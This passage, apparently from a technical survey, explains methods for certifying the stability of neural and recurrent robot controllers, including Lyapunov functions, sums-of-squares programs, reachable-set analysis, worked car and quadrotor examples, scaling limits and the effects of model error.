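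The certificate in the first section, V = x² − 0.6xh + 0.3h² at k = 0.3, follows from this argument with a narrower range of h. When the memory starts empty, it covers starting points out to x = 0.73. Changing the last coefficient to 0.25 extends that to x = 1.01, still well short of the x = 2.7 from which the machine actually recovers. This larger certified region is a tilted ellipse in x and h. At x = 0.8, it covers memory values from about −0.6 to 2.5.

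The new V certifies a larger region but tolerates less error in the motor model. Its proof fails if the motor is 3% stronger than the model assumes, whereas the proof with the old V tolerates about 15%. The machine itself remains stable until the motor is 50% stronger.

In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) used integral quadratic constraints to prove stability for recurrent policies that observe only part of the plant's state. These constraints bound a component's behaviour over time and can also describe parts of the plant that are not known exactly. The proof then covers every plant that satisfies the constraints.

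Gu and colleagues certify the policy during training. This is harder than checking a finished policy because the unknown weights and the unknown coefficients of V multiply each other, which makes the search nonconvex. They obtained convex conditions by changing variables and approximating the remaining terms. Their method alternates policy-gradient training with a projection that moves the policy back into the set that satisfies these conditions. In their experiments, it needed fewer samples than ordinary policy gradients and reached a higher final performance.

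An auditor usually receives a finished policy, so the weights are fixed and the search for V is convex again. But a policy trained without these conditions may have no quadratic certificate even if it is stable. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that these programs require a lot of computation and become numerically unreliable when a network has many neurons.

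### Sums of squares

A sector like the one around tanh admits many functions besides the real one, and V has to fall for all of them. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, therefore prefer exact descriptions. A ReLU unit, which outputs y = max(0, v), satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y − v ≥ 0,  y(y − v) = 0,

and no other y does. If the plant's equations are also polynomial, the whole closed loop becomes a list of polynomial equations and inequalities.

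The proof then uses polynomials that are sums of squares, which can't be negative. To show that a polynomial p is non-negative wherever g ≥ 0, one looks for sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with

p = σ₀ + σ₁g.

Here p is the decrease in V minus a small margin, and g stands for the inequalities that describe the network and the region. The search is again a semidefinite program. It generalises the S-lemma, which uses a quadratic p and a constant σ₁, and allows V to have level sets more complicated than ellipses.

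The July 2025 paper by Detailleur, Ducard and Onder extends the method to recurrent equilibrium networks, a broad class that they say includes LSTMs. They stack the plant state and the hidden state into one vector and treat the rest of the network as a memoryless function. That function can be implicit, meaning some units depend on each other within a single time step. They prove that polynomial constraints can describe the function if it has exactly one output for each input.

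Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation. For new controllers, the paper proposes replacing it with a function of similar shape, cv/√(1 + c²v²). For existing tanh networks, it suggests approximating tanh with the same curve plus an error band. A band of constant width would allow a nonzero command at the target, so the certificate could show only that the state ends up near the target. The paper leaves a closer study of this approximation to later work.

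Their local method starts with a small ellipse around the target and enlarges it in alternating steps, so that the certified region never shrinks. They tested it on

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂,  x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u),

where sat limits the command u to between −1 and 1. As in the two-variable machine, the command is limited, and no controller can bring the state back from |x₂| ≥ 2. The controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five units, trained on 62,500 examples from a conventional optimising controller. The search stopped after seven rounds. According to the published coefficients, the certified region reaches about |x₂| = 0.93 when x₁ = 0. It also includes some states for which the original controller's optimisation has no solution.

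Neither this example nor the paper's other one has a hidden state, so the paper proves compatibility with recurrent networks but does not demonstrate it.

The solver's output also needs checking before it counts as a proof. The published matrix for the certified region has a zero in one corner and entries of up to about 10⁻⁵ beside it, a combination that is impossible in a matrix representing an exact sum of squares. Such errors are normal for a solver that works to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and they probably don't matter here. A strict guarantee would require rounding the numbers and verifying the inequalities in exact arithmetic.

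### Reachable sets of a recurrent loop

A different kind of proof follows a whole set of starting states forward in time. Zhang and Xu (March 2026) did this exactly for closed-loop recurrent ReLU networks in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*.

The method represents sets as hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. The hybrid version adds linear constraints and some vectors whose multiplier must be exactly −1 or 1, so one hybrid zonotope can represent many separate pieces. A ReLU unit adds one of these two-valued multipliers whenever its input could be either positive or negative, so nine such units can produce up to 2⁹ = 512 pieces.

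The method builds the set of all pairs (starting state, state at step t). Restricting the first element to a given set of starting states yields every state the loop can reach from them. Restricting the second element to an unsafe set would give an auditor every starting state that leads there.

To limit computation, the method can replace the exact form of some uncertain units with triangles that contain the units' graphs. The user sets the maximum number of units that keep their exact form, and the method picks those with the largest triangles. The computed sets then contain the true sets but may be larger. If the computed sets avoid the unsafe region, the loop is safe over the period analysed.

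In Zhang and Xu's main example, a controller with eight memory units controls two carts connected by springs, a plant with four variables. From a box of starting states, the number of uncertain units grew from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, 0.4 seconds after the start. They also traced a small unsafe region back to the starting states that reach it at step 5.

The published analysis assumes that every run starts with a hidden state of zero. Zhang and Xu write that the method extends easily to other starting values. An audit needs this extension to cover shoves in the middle of a run.

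A reachable set covers only a finite number of steps, but combining it with a Lyapunov certificate can prove convergence. If every state in the set at step t lies inside a certified region, all the starts converge. For example, the two-variable machine at k = 0.3 starts outside the certified ellipse when x = 2 and its memory is empty. Iterating its equations for 12 steps brings it inside, which proves that this start converges too.

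### A car on a circular path

In November 2026, Ledesma Martin and Pauli worked through the case of a one-metre-long car driving at 2 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 10 metres. Its state has two variables, the distance d from the path and the heading error θ, and the steering angle is limited to 40 degrees. The controller is a feedforward ReLU network with 177 parameters that first learns to imitate a standard linear controller. It then trains together with a neural Lyapunov function of about 320 to 340 parameters.

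Some of these Lyapunov functions are positive by construction, which leaves only the decrease to prove. The most successful neural design, called a PLNet, has the form

V(s) = ½‖G(s) − G(0)‖²,

where s is the state and G is a network that never shrinks a distance by more than a fixed factor. G therefore sends no other state to the same point as the target, so V is zero only there.

To prove that V decreases, the team divides the state space into cells. In each cell, a mixed-integer program computes an upper bound on the change in V, using linear bounds on the car's motion and an exact description of each ReLU. If the bound is negative in every cell, V falls throughout the region. States that violate the condition go back into the training data. Once the original region passes, the program tests larger and larger rings around it without retraining.

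The original region covers |d| ≤ 3 metres and |θ| ≤ 3 radians, an area of 36 in units of metres times radians. The table gives averages over five training runs on a desktop computer:

| Lyapunov function | Certified area | Certified area after expansion | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Input-convex network | 9.3 | 16.2 | 156 s |
| Ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |
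| Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

All runs succeeded within the 15-minute limit. The quadratic function took half as long as the PLNet and certified more than twice the area after expansion. On an inverted pendulum, the PLNet certified the larger area, with an average of 821 compared with 324 for the quadratic. An auditor should therefore try a quadratic function first and use a neural one if the certified region is too small.

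The published areas match the quadratic function that comes with the linear controller. Before expansion, that function's region reaches 3 metres from the path or about 97 degrees of heading error, though not both at once. In the best run, expansion increases these limits to 7 metres or about 225 degrees. A heading error of 225 degrees is physically the same as −135 degrees, so the largest areas count some situations twice.

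### Quadrotors and policies trained by reinforcement learning

Flying robots have more state variables. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) certified a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six variables for its position, tilt and velocities. The paper verified the conditions in a box that extends 0.75 either side of the target in each position variable and up to 90 degrees in tilt. As with the car, the certified region is a sublevel set inside the box.

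*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) comes closer to a recurrent policy. Its quadrotor doesn't observe its own state and has only six lidar distance readings. A neural observer estimates the state, and a neural controller acts on the estimate. The estimate carries over from step to step, so it serves as a hidden state. The Lyapunov function has to cover both the real state and the error in the estimate, for a total of 12 variables. The paper describes the result as the first formal neural certificate for this system.

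The training objective had to change to make this possible. An earlier formulation required V to decrease throughout a fixed box, and for the quadrotor the search for violations always found some. The 2024 method requires V to decrease only inside the sublevel set it certifies. It also fixes the structure of the controller's memory in advance. An LSTM trained by reinforcement learning has no variables designed to match the plant's state, so a good form for V is much harder to guess.

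Reinforcement learning does provide one candidate, the value function, which estimates future reward from each state. If J is the discounted future cost and c the cost of the current step, then J(s) = c(s) + γJ(s⁺). J therefore falls only when

c(s) > (1 − γ)J(s⁺).

With γ = 0.99, the current cost must exceed 1% of the discounted future cost. A robot that must pass from a low-cost posture through a high-cost one can violate this condition even if it eventually reaches its target.

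*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) adds a neural correction to the value function of policies trained by PPO or SAC. It also relaxes the decrease condition, so V may rise for a while if a weighted combination of its values over the next several steps is low enough. This suits disturbances that grow before they fade, like those in the two-variable matrix example from the section on step-to-step stability.

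Unlike the ordinary condition, the relaxed one lets the state leave the sublevel set as long as it comes back. If a robot could hit the floor during such an excursion, the auditor would also have to bound how far the state moves outside the set.

### How large a system anyone can certify

*Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, August 2026) develops a related relaxation and tests how it scales. In this paper, "recurrent" refers to trajectories that return to a set within a fixed time, not to recurrent networks.

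Under this condition, the distance to the target can itself serve as V, so no one has to search for a special function. The computer simulates one trajectory from the centre of a small ball of radius r. If L bounds how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, every other trajectory from the ball stays within re^(Lt) of it. The whole ball passes if, at some time t within the limit,

e^(αt)(‖s(t)‖ + re^(Lt)) ≤ ‖s(0)‖ − r,

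where s(t) is the simulated state relative to the target and α is the required rate of convergence. For a round or box-shaped region centred on the target, this check is sufficient. Balls that fail are split into smaller ones.

On three-variable test systems, this method took 50 to 131 seconds, compared with 55 to 633 seconds for a sum-of-squares program, and it proved a faster rate of convergence. On two-variable systems, the sum-of-squares program was much faster, taking about one second compared with 8 to 103. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. For d variables, each layer of the initial grid has 3ᵈ − 1 cells, which is 8 for two variables and 728 for six. For the 67-variable humanoid that gets up from the floor, a single layer would need about 10³² cells.

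The main examples have the following sizes:

| Work | System | State variables | Controller's memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Linear plant with a limited input | 2 | None |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Car on a circular path | 2 | None |
| Zhang and Xu | Two carts | 4 | 8 units |
| *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | Planar quadrotor with lidar | 6 | An estimate of the state |
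| Siegelmann and colleagues | Coupled oscillators | Up to 6 | No separate controller |

The LSTM quadruped's memory consists of 256 numbers. A general quadratic V in these numbers has 32,896 coefficients, and a general polynomial of degree four has about 186 million. These counts leave out the robot's body and the extra variables that describe the network's units. Special structure could greatly reduce the counts, but late-2026 papers such as Ledesma Martin and Pauli's still leave higher-dimensional systems for future work.

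### What a certificate for a gait would need

Most certificates concern a fixed point because it is easy to locate and the Lyapunov function V only has to be zero at that point. For a limit cycle, V must be zero along the entire orbit and positive around it, but there is usually no known formula for the orbit of a trained policy. A recorded gait is only an approximation, so the first task is to prove that a closed orbit exists near it.

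The step-to-step map reduces the gait to a fixed point, which makes the stability proof short for a very simple walker. The energy of Ahn and Hogan's point-mass walker follows E(n+1) = 0.25E(n) + 102, with a fixed point at 136 joules. The function V = (E − 136)² shrinks to one sixteenth of its value at each step. The walker needs at least 13 joules to get over its front leg. If it has that much, it will have at least 105 joules at the next landing, so it can always take another step, and the proof covers the whole basin.

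For a neural policy, there is no such formula for a step. The LSTM quadruped chooses about 22 actions in one gait cycle, so a proof about one application of the map has to bound all of those network evaluations and the body's motion between them. It also has to cover every possible landing time and feet that slip or bounce. Small overestimates accumulate at each stage, and the bounds may be too loose to prove anything by the end of the stride. In Zhang and Xu's much smaller loop, the number of uncertain units tripled between step 2 and step 5.

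Some certificates for fixed points can also miss a small, unwanted cycle. Close to the target, the decrease in V approaches zero and becomes hard to verify numerically, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood from the check. They acknowledge that the result doesn't establish convergence to the target itself. At k = 0.5, the two-variable machine oscillates forever, with x ranging between about -0.46 and 0.46. A certificate could still be valid if the neighbourhood it excluded contained this whole orbit. An auditor should ask how large the excluded neighbourhood is, and test the linearised loop at the target separately.

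### When the model is wrong

A certificate is a theorem about a set of equations, and the real machine may not obey them. Suppose that the motor in the two-variable machine applies each command one step late. At k = 0.3 the eigenvalues of the closed loop then solve

λ³ − 1.6λ² + 0.55λ + 0.3 = 0,

and one pair has modulus 1.04. Small disturbances now grow by almost 4% per step, so the target repels nearby states. Both certificates for k = 0.3 are still mathematically correct, but the command in transit is an extra state variable that V does not include. Such delays are realistic. On their 300-dollar quadruped, Weddington and colleagues measured one of nearly four control steps.

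All the worked examples above rely on simplified models. The car moves at a constant speed and its tyres never slip. Zhang and Xu replace the carts' equations with a trained network of four units, so their sets are exact for that network but not necessarily for the carts. Harting and colleagues build neural models whose regions of attraction are known exactly, but these models approximate the real system only as well as the training data allow.

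A stability proof can account for model error by covering a set of possible plants, as Gu and colleagues do with their uncertain plants. The Lyapunov function V then has to decrease for every plant in the set, which usually makes the certified region smaller. The proof covers only the kinds of error included in the set, so one that allows for a range of motor strengths does not cover an extra delay.

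Random disturbances weaken the conclusion in a different way. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, prove that if V falls on average throughout the set V < c, a start at s stays in the set and converges with probability at least

1 − V(s)/c.

If V starts at a tenth of the limit, the system has at least a 90% chance of settling at the target. This guaranteed probability drops to zero at the edge of the set. The theorem also assumes that the noise vanishes at the target. A robot with constant sensor noise never settles exactly, so one could prove at most that it probably stays nearby for a given time.

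An auditor can look for model errors by recording the real machine's state and calculating V at each step. For a recurrent policy, the recording must include the hidden state, because V can't be calculated without it. If V rises where the certificate requires it to fall, either the model is wrong or the recorded state is incomplete. A single clear rise is enough to show that the proof doesn't apply to that machine, but a run in which V always falls doesn't validate the model everywhere.
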